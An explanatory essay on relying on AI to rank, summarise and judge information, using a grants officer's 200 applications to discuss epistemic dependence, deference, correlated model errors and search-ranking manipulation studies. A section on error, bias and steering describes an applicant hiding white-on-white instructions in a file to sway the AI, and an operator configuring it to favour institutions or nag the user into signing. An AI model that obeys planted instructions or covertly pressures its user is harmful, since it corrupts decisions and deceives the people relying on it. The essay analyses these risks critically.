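# Dependence on AI for prioritising, drafting and judging information, and how it can be used to manipulate people

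## What people hand over when an AI handles their information

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and can then write and assess text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs, and "AI" here refers to these chatbots unless another kind is named. People use them to decide what to read first, summarise it, put their thoughts into words, edit the result, and get an opinion on whether something is true or any good. Secretaries, editors, research assistants and referees have long done this work for people who could pay them, and an LLM does all of it in seconds for anyone with an internet connection.

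At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. The most detailed count of what people use AI for covers only ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of conversations within a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Writing, which here means drafting and especially editing, fell from 36% to 24%. It still accounts for 40% of work-related messages, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages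 Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

These figures come from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025, so they exclude licences that employers buy for their staff. They also count messages, not decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" only for cases where a person takes an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison with alternatives or thought. Asking for background information need not be delegation, but it may become so if the person acts on the answer. Nobody knows how many people delegate in this sense, because most studies have measured willingness or self-reported use rather than observing people's decisions.

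### A grants officer with 200 applications

A grants officer at a charitable foundation might have 200 applications, three weeks and money for a handful of awards. An AI ranks the applications and shortlists 20. It summarises those 20, recommends an award or a refusal for each, and drafts and edits the decision letters, which she signs.

Ranking applications requires judgment about what matters. Suppose the foundation's call asks for promising work of public benefit. Someone has to decide whether a modest project that will surely succeed should rank above an ambitious one that will probably fail. When the AI ranks the applications, it makes that decision throughout the list, and the officer sees the resulting order but not the trade-off behind it.

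The AI's shortlist also sets the cutoff for what is good enough. The officer will probably never open the other 180 files. She might notice that the AI has overrated one of the 20 when she reads about it, but nothing in the rest of her work will alert her if it has underrated one of the 180.

When the officer relies on an AI summary of an application, she hands over the judgement about what matters in it. A summary that reduces thirty pages to half a page may leave out a failed pilot study, even if every sentence in it is accurate. The officer's opinion of the application is sincerely her own, but she forms it from material the AI selected.

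The officer most obviously hands over judgement when she asks the AI for a recommendation, because making one requires weighing the applications' merits against each other. The handover is least obvious in the letters. A refusal has to give a reason, and the officer may not have settled on one until she read the AI's draft. Editing can also change the foundation's position. To make a letter crisper, the AI might change "we could not fund this project in this round" to "we do not fund projects of this kind", and an applicant who should have tried again next year might not reapply.

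### Dependence, evaluation and deference

*Delegated evaluation* means letting an AI judge how true, good, relevant or important something is, and acting on its judgment. People do this when they act on an AI's rankings, shortlists or recommendations. They also do it when they rely on its summaries, even if they didn't ask for an evaluation, because leaving a sentence out amounts to rating it unimportant.

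*Epistemic dependence* is the wider condition of believing or deciding something based on another's work, which one has not checked and often could not. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the idea its standard form in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which considers cases where a layman has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe some proposition. The layman has not done the inquiry himself and may lack the competence to do it. He may also be unable to assess the expert's evidence, or even to understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig's example is his belief in relativity physics, whose mathematics he could not follow.

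The officer depends on the AI for two reasons. She could judge most of the applications well herself if she had time, but there are 200 of them. She could not judge a proposal in protein chemistry even if she had all year. For that she would need another expert, and as Hardwig points out, asking another expert only extends and refines the reliance.

Hardwig also noticed that, oddly, reasons of this sort support trusting the source but not the claim itself. When the officer believes application 12 is strong because the AI ranked it high, she has a reason to trust the AI, but it adds nothing to the case for application 12. That case would be no stronger if five colleagues read the same ranking and agreed with her. An *independent check* is one whose errors do not share a cause with the AI's errors. A colleague who works from the AI's summary does not provide one, however careful he is.

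Hardwig was writing about human experts who had carried out sustained inquiry. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Research, extend his point to AI that curates information and gives advice. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny such systems have justified beliefs at all, but set the question aside, arguing that the effect on people is what matters for ethics and safety. That seems right for describing the dependence, but showing when it is reasonable requires a separate argument.

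*Deference* means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own, rather than weighing it as evidence. If the officer thought application 31 was middling and the AI ranked it first, she could weigh the ranking by moving the application up somewhat, or defer by dropping her opinion and taking the AI's. She never formed an opinion on most of the 200 applications, so she has nothing to weigh the ranking against, and using it at all means deferring to it.

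A person can defer to an AI because she has concluded that it is better at the task, or she can fall into the habit without deciding to. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists and engineers knew about it long before LLMs. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were one's own. In the letters example, the officer may well remember the draft's reason as her own a month later.

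### Who decides

Through all of this the officer keeps the right to decide, but she may have lost effective control over what is decided. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the first *formal authority* and the second *real authority*. Their examples are boards and managers, supervisors and workers, and thesis advisers and students.

In their model a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them and proposes one. By spending effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent likewise becomes informed with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts the informed agent's proposal, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number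 above 0 and up to 1 that measures how far the two parties' interests coincide. Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, the principal can therefore expect

*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α · *B*.

In this model, it is reasonable for a principal who knows nothing to rubber-stamp the agent's proposals, because overruling them at random would probably leave her worse off. Real authority therefore passes to whoever has the information.

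Now suppose the officer checks two of the 20 recommendations against the full applications and signs all 20. The AI in effect decides the other 18. *E* is 0.1, and if the AI is always well informed (*e* = 1), her expected result is 0.91*B* when α is 0.9 and 0.55*B* when α is 0.5. Doubling her checks to four files raises the lower figure only to 0.60*B*. The result depends almost entirely on α, which is how closely the AI's output tracks what the foundation wants, and two files are too few to estimate α well.

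The model fits the officer's case imperfectly, and most of the differences make her position worse. An informed principal in the model knows the worth of every candidate project, whereas the officer who has examined two shortlisted files still knows nothing about the 180 that never reached her. Aghion and Tirole also assume that an uninformed agent would rather admit ignorance than propose something, but an LLM can produce an equally fluent recommendation whether or not it has good grounds. They find that leaving an agent some real authority helps mainly because he shows more initiative when he expects to get his way. Software is unlikely to respond that way, so the officer gives up control in return for speed instead.

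Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A principal with too many matters under her authority "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". They mention the external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they only get involved once it is finished. An officer who first sees the applications as 20 summaries with recommendations is in much the same position.

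Her signature does not reveal any of this, since it looks the same on the two letters she checked and the 18 she did not. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes the same point about programming assistants that ask people to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available. Someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. Lumbroso grants that a one-word approval can also follow real deliberation, provided the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would ask whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest what the machine proposes. The officer has the information somewhere in her files, but she doesn't have the time.

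### Error, bias and steering

Suppose a good application ends up in 140th place. There are at least three quite different ways this could have happened.

The AI may simply have made a mistake. For example, it may have misread £40,000 in a budget table as £400,000 and marked the project down as extravagant. This mistake doesn't affect the next application, and with luck such mistakes fall on good and bad proposals alike.

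The AI may also be biased without anyone intending it. For example, it might favour polished, confident prose and rank applicants lower if they write plainly or in a second language. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that LLMs carry preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action. These preferences come from training and developers' decisions, not from users, who may adopt them unknowingly if they take the output for neutral information. Unlike scattered errors, a bias skews results in the same direction every time, including at every other foundation that uses the same system.

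Someone may also have steered the AI. A rival applicant could have put a *hidden instruction* in his file, which is text meant to change what the AI says, placed where an AI will read it and a person will not, such as white letters on a white page. The *operator* (the company or person who configures the AI for its users, as distinct from the developer who trained it) could have set it to favour certain institutions. Other parties can steer it in other ways. A steered AI can be accurate on every application except the ones that matter to whoever is steering it, and that person can change tactics once the officer starts checking.

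In all three cases, the officer sees the same list, with a good application in 140th place. Bengio and colleagues, classifying the risks of AI in general, put influence and manipulation under malicious use, unreliability under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. This classification is sensible, but it depends on causes, which the person receiving the output usually cannot see.

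### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation* is steering people's beliefs or choices by getting around their own reasoning, typically because they do not notice it. This definition works for most purposes, though philosophers dispute nearly every part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

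*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account of manipulation in discussions of technology, treats concealment as essential. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion, which offers her reasons she can assess, and coercion, which leaves her only one rational option, are both done openly. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also use framing or play on desires and fears without saying anything false.

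The steered ranking fits this well. The officer knows that the AI influences her, because she asked it to, but she could not easily find out that something other than merit determined the order. The steering also exploits her lack of time to read 200 files.

However, some manipulation seems to be completely open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her, and she cancels the trip. In another borrowed case, a man competing for a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilting and temptation are probably attempts at covert influence that failed to stay covert, and that once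 the target knows about an influence, she can take account of it in deciding. This is hard to accept in the father's case, because he hid nothing and got what he wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone to counter the weaker claim that manipulators must at least hide their intentions.

Klenk concedes that requiring manipulation to be secret cleanly distinguished it from coercion. Without that requirement, another criterion is needed, and he proposed carelessness. That word led people to picture someone lazy, so in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference. The manipulator chooses methods because they work, without caring whether they reveal good reasons to the other person.

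The choice of definition affects whether the officer counts as manipulated. Suppose the operator has set the AI to add the line "Delays cause real distress to applicants" whenever she hesitates over a recommendation. She knows what the line is for, but by the fortieth time she gives in. On the hidden-influence account, this is not successful manipulation, and disclosure would be a complete remedy for manipulation generally. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the line is there because it gets signatures, whether or not that is disclosed.

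Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation threatens a person's autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation has reduced autonomy needs empirical evidence and is not true by definition.

Writers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does, so by their definition an AI that marks down plain prose because of its training manipulates nobody, even if it does harm. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, instead considers whether an influence is accidental, so recommender systems and generative AI could manipulate people even if nobody intended it. It is harder to classify a case in which an operator learns that the ranking favours polished prose,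 finds that clients like the results and leaves the ranking unchanged.

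## When it is reasonable to rely on an AI's judgement

The grants officer could read all 200 applications herself instead of using the AI. In three working weeks, she would have about 36 minutes for each, and some run to thirty pages. She would still not understand the protein chemistry, and by the third week she would be making mistakes of her own. It is therefore reasonable for her to use the AI, even if it isn't excellent, provided it does better than she would in the time she has and she has some reason to think that it does.

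Hardwig made the general case for relying on experts in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself, because a layman who insists on thinking for himself in a field he has not studied will end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than he could have taken from an expert. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given figure in it.

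His argument assumes, though, that the expert has good reasons and that the layman has grounds for thinking so. Both assumptions are in doubt with an AI. It may not have reasons of the right kind, and the officer may be unable to tell a reliable system from one that only sounds reliable.

### Does an AI have reasons to pass on?

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that LLMs reliably transmit information whose grounds people worked out earlier, but lack "reflective" justification, which requires a grasp of the grounds on which a claim counts as true. Someone who takes an answer from an LLM may well end up with a true belief without knowing why it is true. Hila worries that if whole professions work this way, fewer people will understand what they assert.

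*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk through a network of words and word fragments, where each step depends on how likely each word or fragment is to follow the text so far. Nothing in that process separates true continuations from false ones. The paper argues that an LLM has no beliefs, and that it gives an accurate answer when the statistics of language happen to match the facts or when some outside mechanism constrains it.

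The standard reply comes from *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can state the reasons. It is reasonable to consult a thermometer before choosing a coat, even though the thermometer has no beliefs about the weather. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which counts against any account of authority that requires beliefs. Even Hila accepts that people who cannot grasp the grounds of a claim can meet their intellectual duties by consistently assessing how reliable its source is.

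The reply succeeds against the claim that nobody could be justified in relying on an LLM. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Guessing would have got 25% right, and the best model got 90.5%, which is too far above chance for "happens to coincide" to be a good description. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better point that still holds, which is that wrong answers come out of the same process as right ones and so read just as well.

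Reliabilism also has an old difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. A process is reliable only at a particular kind of task, so someone has to specify the task before calling it reliable. Manrique and colleagues also had the same models write answers to 737 questions on Colombian law, and two LLM judges compared these with expert reference answers. No model averaged above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures overlap with the reference answer, so it does not mean that 45% of the answers were right. Whether the best model is reliable on Colombian law therefore depends on whether the user wants it to pick an option or write an opinion.

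### What a novice can find out

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and most of this evidence has a different value when the expert is an AI.

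A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman thought she might still learn something from how each expert handles the other's objections. This is weak evidence, because a debater can answer quickly and still be wrong, and it is weaker with an LLM, which can produce a fluent reply to almost anything. In the Colombian test, models whose written answers addressed the question more directly tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.46 across the 15 models). An argument helps more when it contains something a novice can look up, such as a statute number. She should look it up, because only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist.

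We trust people's credentials partly because someone who can pass a law exam can usually do related things that the exam didn't test. Benchmark scores are the AI equivalent, but a high score may carry over poorly to related tasks. Manrique and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy predicted very well which models would write better answers (a rank correlation of 0.94) but greatly overstated how good those answers would be. A benchmark can therefore help the officer choose between two AIs, but it is a poor guide to whether she should use either.

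Whether a good test score is a reason to rely on an AI also depends on who graded the test. Developers often have one LLM grade another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that an LLM judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

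Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe how people assess a speaker's competence, incentives and possible deceit before believing what they hear. The officer should apply this test to the company that trained the AI and to the operator, because both have commercial interests. Lange counts it in favour of AI authorities that they work without social or economic pressures, but this is true only of the software itself. A supplier that sells ranking software only to foundations has little reason to favour any particular applicant, but one that also sells a tool for writing applications has a reason to favour applicants who use it.

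Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who doesn't understand astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. An AI's track record is easier to build than a human expert's, because the officer can test the AI whenever she likes. She can run it on the applications from five years ago and compare its recommendations with how the projects turned out, which few human advisers would agree to do within a week.

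This kind of check has limits. She knows the outcome only for projects that the foundation funded, the AI's training data may have included the published results, and no later event settles whether a project was "of public benefit". A small sample can also make the AI look more reliable than it is. If she checks 30 recommendations and finds no mistake, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

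An AI's record on one set of cases is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy on one set of 400 pairs and 71% on a different set of 300. Someone who had tested them only on the easier set would have expected about 8 errors per 100 pairs on the harder one, where they averaged 29.

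### When two AIs agree

An officer who doubts one AI may ask another. Goldman warned that the agreement of further experts adds nothing if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's disciples would. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. LLMs from rival companies can share training data, training methods and blind spots, even though they are not each other's disciples, so how far their errors are independent has to be measured.

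Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

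The 60% figure is easy to misread. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it does not tell the officer how often a second model will be wrong when the first one is. Hossain and colleagues supply what is missing. Across their three judges, the errors on the easier set had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that the judges always failed together. If two judges each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

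*p*² + ρ · *p* · (1 − *p*).

Suppose two judges each err 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 6% of cases (0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09), so when the first judge is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time. Because each judge chooses between only two responses, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

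Agreement between two such AIs should reassure the officer less than it would if their errors were independent. Out of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, they would agree on 92 and be wrong on 6 of those, so an agreed answer still has about a 6.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for one AI alone. With independent errors, the chance would be 1.2%. The second AI therefore gives her a little over a third of the reduction in risk that an independent one would.

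A panel of similar AI models is worth fewer independent judges than it has members. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation between its members. By this formula, their panel of three is worth about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. They caution that the estimate measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

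Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 language models he tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models he fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted half that rate or less. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and his interval runs from 3% to 8%. But taking a vote among the models cannot help on such problems, because none of them has the right answer.

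In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. This conclusion is a little too strong for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the vote beat 11 of the 15.

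*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors in probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations reflect the size and direction of each error, so they are not comparable with Hossain and colleagues' 0.56. But they suggest that two people who study a question separately can check each other better than two chatbots can.

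However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement across a panel of models can identify correct reasoning better than software built to score it, though only to the extent that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Choosing models with uncorrelated errors can mean accepting less accurate ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the leading models' errors and those of small open models, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A mixed panel of 11 provided far more independent evidence than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

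Disagreement between the two AIs is a more useful signal than agreement. In the example with 10% error rates, the second AI contradicts the first on 4 of the 10 recommendations that the first gets wrong. The officer can catch those errors with little effort, so she should look at every recommendation on which the AIs disagree, but she should not treat the rest as checked.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

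Even if the AI passes these tests as well as could be expected, the officer must decide what to do with her own opinion about an application. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the question rather than simply be added to them, a view known as *preemption*. Lange instead defends a *total evidence* view, in which the authority's verdict is a strong reason to be weighed with the others.

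The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no recommendations and the officer on 70%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34 applications in 100, and the AI will be right about 27 of those. If she overrules it on a random half of the 34, she will be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if she always follows the AI. Adding her own reasons to the AI's recommendation therefore seems only to make her decisions less accurate.

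The flaw is in the word "random", because the officer may have evidence about a particular applicant. She may have visited one, for example, and found that the pilot project had closed. If she is right 95% of the time when she has evidence like that, the odds that she is right are 19 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the AI. When they disagree, she is therefore more likely to be right, by about 2 to 1. A defender of preemption can answer that the AI was never an authority on this question because it lacked the central fact, but then the two views lead to much the same conduct.

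They still differ on how confident she should be, which matters more. A strict preemptionist is 90% confident in every recommendation, whatever she had thought herself. But with the same figures as before, the AI is right 95% of the time when she agrees with it and only 79% of the time when she disagrees. Her own opinion isn't reliable enough to overrule the AI, but it can show her which files to reopen. To use it this way, she has to form it before she sees the AI's answer, which takes time she may not have.

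Lange's objections to preemption are more about how people behave around AI. A strong record can make a system look infallible, so users assume it has already taken their own information into account. An AI that also shapes what people read can make a bad source hard to recognise, and it lacks the hesitation that shows when a human expert is struggling. Users who give up their own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict also have nothing left to reason from.

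He proposes that the user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage. The user should withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, like the closed pilot project.

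This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the theory behind it. Lange defines his view as weighing the AI's output together with one's own reasons, but under the procedure, the user defers unless an alarm goes off, which is closer to preemption with exceptions. The procedure also depends on the officer noticing the alarms. She has no opinion or outside information on most of the 200 applications, so two of the four alarms could go off only if she consulted an expert or read the file. Lange thinks few current AI systems would qualify for default deference. He mentions narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation as coming close. A general chatbot ranking grant applications is far from meeting that standard.

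### Trust as not asking

Lange wants users to stay alert, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to doubt that they can. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that trusting something, in one important sense, means relying on it while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope, for example, climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People can trust objects in this way as well as each other, and Nguyen thinks they must, because nobody can keep everything under review. Such trust makes them very vulnerable. Nguyen calls it "agential gullibility" when people are too quick to make an outside resource part of their own thinking and acting.

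If Nguyen is right, staying vigilant makes an AI less convenient to use. An officer who questions every recommendation saves little time, but must question some of them to supervise the AI at all. Climbers handle this by inspecting the rope before they set off rather than halfway up. The officer could likewise test the AI thoroughly before each funding round and then accept most of its recommendations without questioning them.

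Relying on an LLM is harder to justify than relying on a rope, because an LLM does hundreds of different jobs through the same text box and an update can change it overnight. Someone who has rightly stopped worrying about its spelling corrections can easily stop worrying about its legal advice too, without ever having tested that advice.

### Deciding what to check

So the officer should first ask how reliable the AI is on this kind of question, compared with what she would otherwise do. How accurate it has to be before following it beats deciding alone also depends on how well she can spot its errors. She then has to consider what a check costs. If *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that her check would catch the error, and *L* the loss if she doesn't catch it, a check is worth its cost *c* when

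*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose reading one application carefully costs her £80 worth of time. She thinks the AI is wrong about 5% of the projects it recommends, that she would catch half of those mistakes, and that funding a bad project would waste £20,000. Reading a recommended application is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × £20,000, or £500, which is more than the £80 it costs, so she should read all 20 on the shortlist.

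For the 180 that the AI left out, she might put the chance that each deserved an award at 1%, and the loss from missing one that did at only £5,000, since another decent project would get the money. Reading one is then worth £25, too little to justify reading them all. The 1% is a guess, though. Reading a random 30 wouldn't confirm a figure that low, but it would probably show if the AI's ranking had gone badly wrong, so reading each of those 30 is worth more than £25.

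The time needed to check an AI's work varies widely with what it provides. A budget total takes a minute to verify. A summary with page references takes longer, and one without them may take as long as reading the original, in which case the summary saves no time. For the protein chemistry proposal, *d* is close to zero, so the officer should pay a chemist for a day if the award is large.

The formula treats errors as accidents, so it fails when someone can steer the AI towards an error that benefits them. A good track record is then little evidence that the AI will be right this time. The officer needs a check that this person can't influence, even on a question the AI has always answered correctly before. Similarly, a retailer's chatbot may be reliable about sizes, voltages and delivery dates, but a customer should ask elsewhere whether the cheaper model would do just as well.

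## Having an AI rank and select what is read

The officer can check only the applications she looks at, and the AI influences which ones those are by ranking all 200. People tend to read a ranked list from the top and stop when they have enough or run out of time, so whoever orders the list largely decides what they consider. In material for a US Senate committee, Epstein (2023) cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which 32.5% went to the first result, 17.6% to the second, and 8.5% to anything beyond the first page.

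An item's influence on readers is roughly

chance that a reader examines it × its effect once examined.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues found in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021) that about 55% of people opened the first of ten search results and about 15% opened the sixth. Suppose an article would change the mind of one reader in five. It would change the minds of 11% of searchers if ranked first (0.55 × 0.20) and 3% if ranked sixth (0.15 × 0.20). To have the same influence from sixth place as from first, it would have to convince 73% of the people who opened it, which few articles could do.

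In the formula, position affects only whether someone reads an article. But position could also affect how much they believe it, since readers may assume the top result is the best. Researchers have spent a decade trying to separate these two effects.

### The search engine manipulation experiments

Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on this in 2015. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them about Australia's 2010 election, because they assumed Americans would have no firm views on Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. It gave everyone the same 30 real web pages but ranked them differently for each group. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those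 most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group got a ranking that favoured neither. Participants then said again how they would vote.

In the first experiment, the number of people backing the candidate their ranking favoured rose by 48.4%, and three quarters of the people in the biased groups showed no sign of noticing the bias. In the third, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to third place. Nobody noticed the bias, and support still rose by 36.7%. When they repeated this version with 2,100 people across the United States, support rose by 37.1%. They also tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 election, who knew the candidates well, and the rise there was 10.6%.

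Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that these percentages add together shifts towards opposing candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one. In the first experiment, 14 of the 15 extra votes went to Gillard. They came from a group in which only 8 of 34 people had backed her at the start, so she might have gained some of those votes whatever the ranking.

The large American experiment gives stronger evidence. Each group had 700 people. Votes for Gillard rose by 172 in the group whose ranking favoured her and by 44 in the control group, so the ranking accounts for about 128, or 18 people in every 100. The same calculation for Abbott gives 19. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* explains that the published figure of 37.1%, which is about twice as large, equals the winning margin afterwards in a group that starts evenly split. If 18.5 people in every 100 change sides,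 a tie becomes 68.5 to 31.5, which is a margin of 37 points.

In India, each favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the voters in the relevant group, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how many would have moved anyway. Press reports often mention shifts of up to 80%. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American sample, one of many subgroups that Epstein and Robertson examined. Zweig points out that anyone who tests enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

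The Indian result is probably the better guide to a real campaign, but the American one is closer to the officer's situation, because she has no prior opinion on most of the applications. Neither result shows that anyone has manipulated an election in this way. *Search Engine Agendas*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Epstein acknowledged there was no evidence of a search company doing so, and that Google denied it.

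### Why the order matters

Epstein has since replicated the effect several times. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) reported a 39.0% shift in voting preferences. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested people without strong views and found that the number choosing the view favoured by the search results rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on the origins of homosexuality. The rise on artificial intelligence was from 124 to 155 people out of 246, or about 13 more in every 100.

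Draws and colleagues, who are independent of Epstein, got a different result. They analysed responses from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each person had seen ten search results, five for and five against, and only the order varied. People changed their opinions about as much when the two sides were mixed as when all the pages on one side came first. The data were about 8.6 times more likely if the order made no difference than if it did.

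However, this test measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. If one ranking pushes people towards supporting zoos and the reverse ranking pushes others away, the average distance may look the same as with no push. When Draws and colleagues looked at direction in an unplanned analysis, they found signs of an effect. Under the most one-sided order, people who saw the supporting pages first moved 0.50 points towards support on a seven-point scale, while those who saw the opposing pages first moved 0.17 points away from it.

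Their other unplanned analyses suggest why. People tended to move towards whichever side they had read more of (a correlation of 0.34), and the 77 people who read equally from both sides ended up no closer to the side that came first. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) also found that the bias in a ranking predicted changes of opinion only when people had clicked on at least one result. So order seems to work mainly by determining what people read, which is the first part of the formula. This would also explain why Epstein's effects are larger, since all or nearly all of the six results on the first page his participants saw favoured the same candidate.

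Draws and colleagues mention earlier research in which alerting people to a biased ranking weakened its effect, because they opened more results and a more balanced selection of them. Noticing the bias without an alert may not weaken the effect. In the large American experiment, the rise was 45.0% among people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who did not. Only 120 people noticed, so the difference could easily be chance.

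### When an AI answer comes first

A search engine gives its users a list to work through, but Gutoreva and colleagues warn that AI can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface. The user gets an answer, perhaps with some links. Nearly everyone reads the answer, so the AI's choice of sources matters more than the order of the links below it.

For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary, compared with 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. If a source would persuade one in five of its readers but only 1% of people open it, it persuades 2 people in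 every 1,000.

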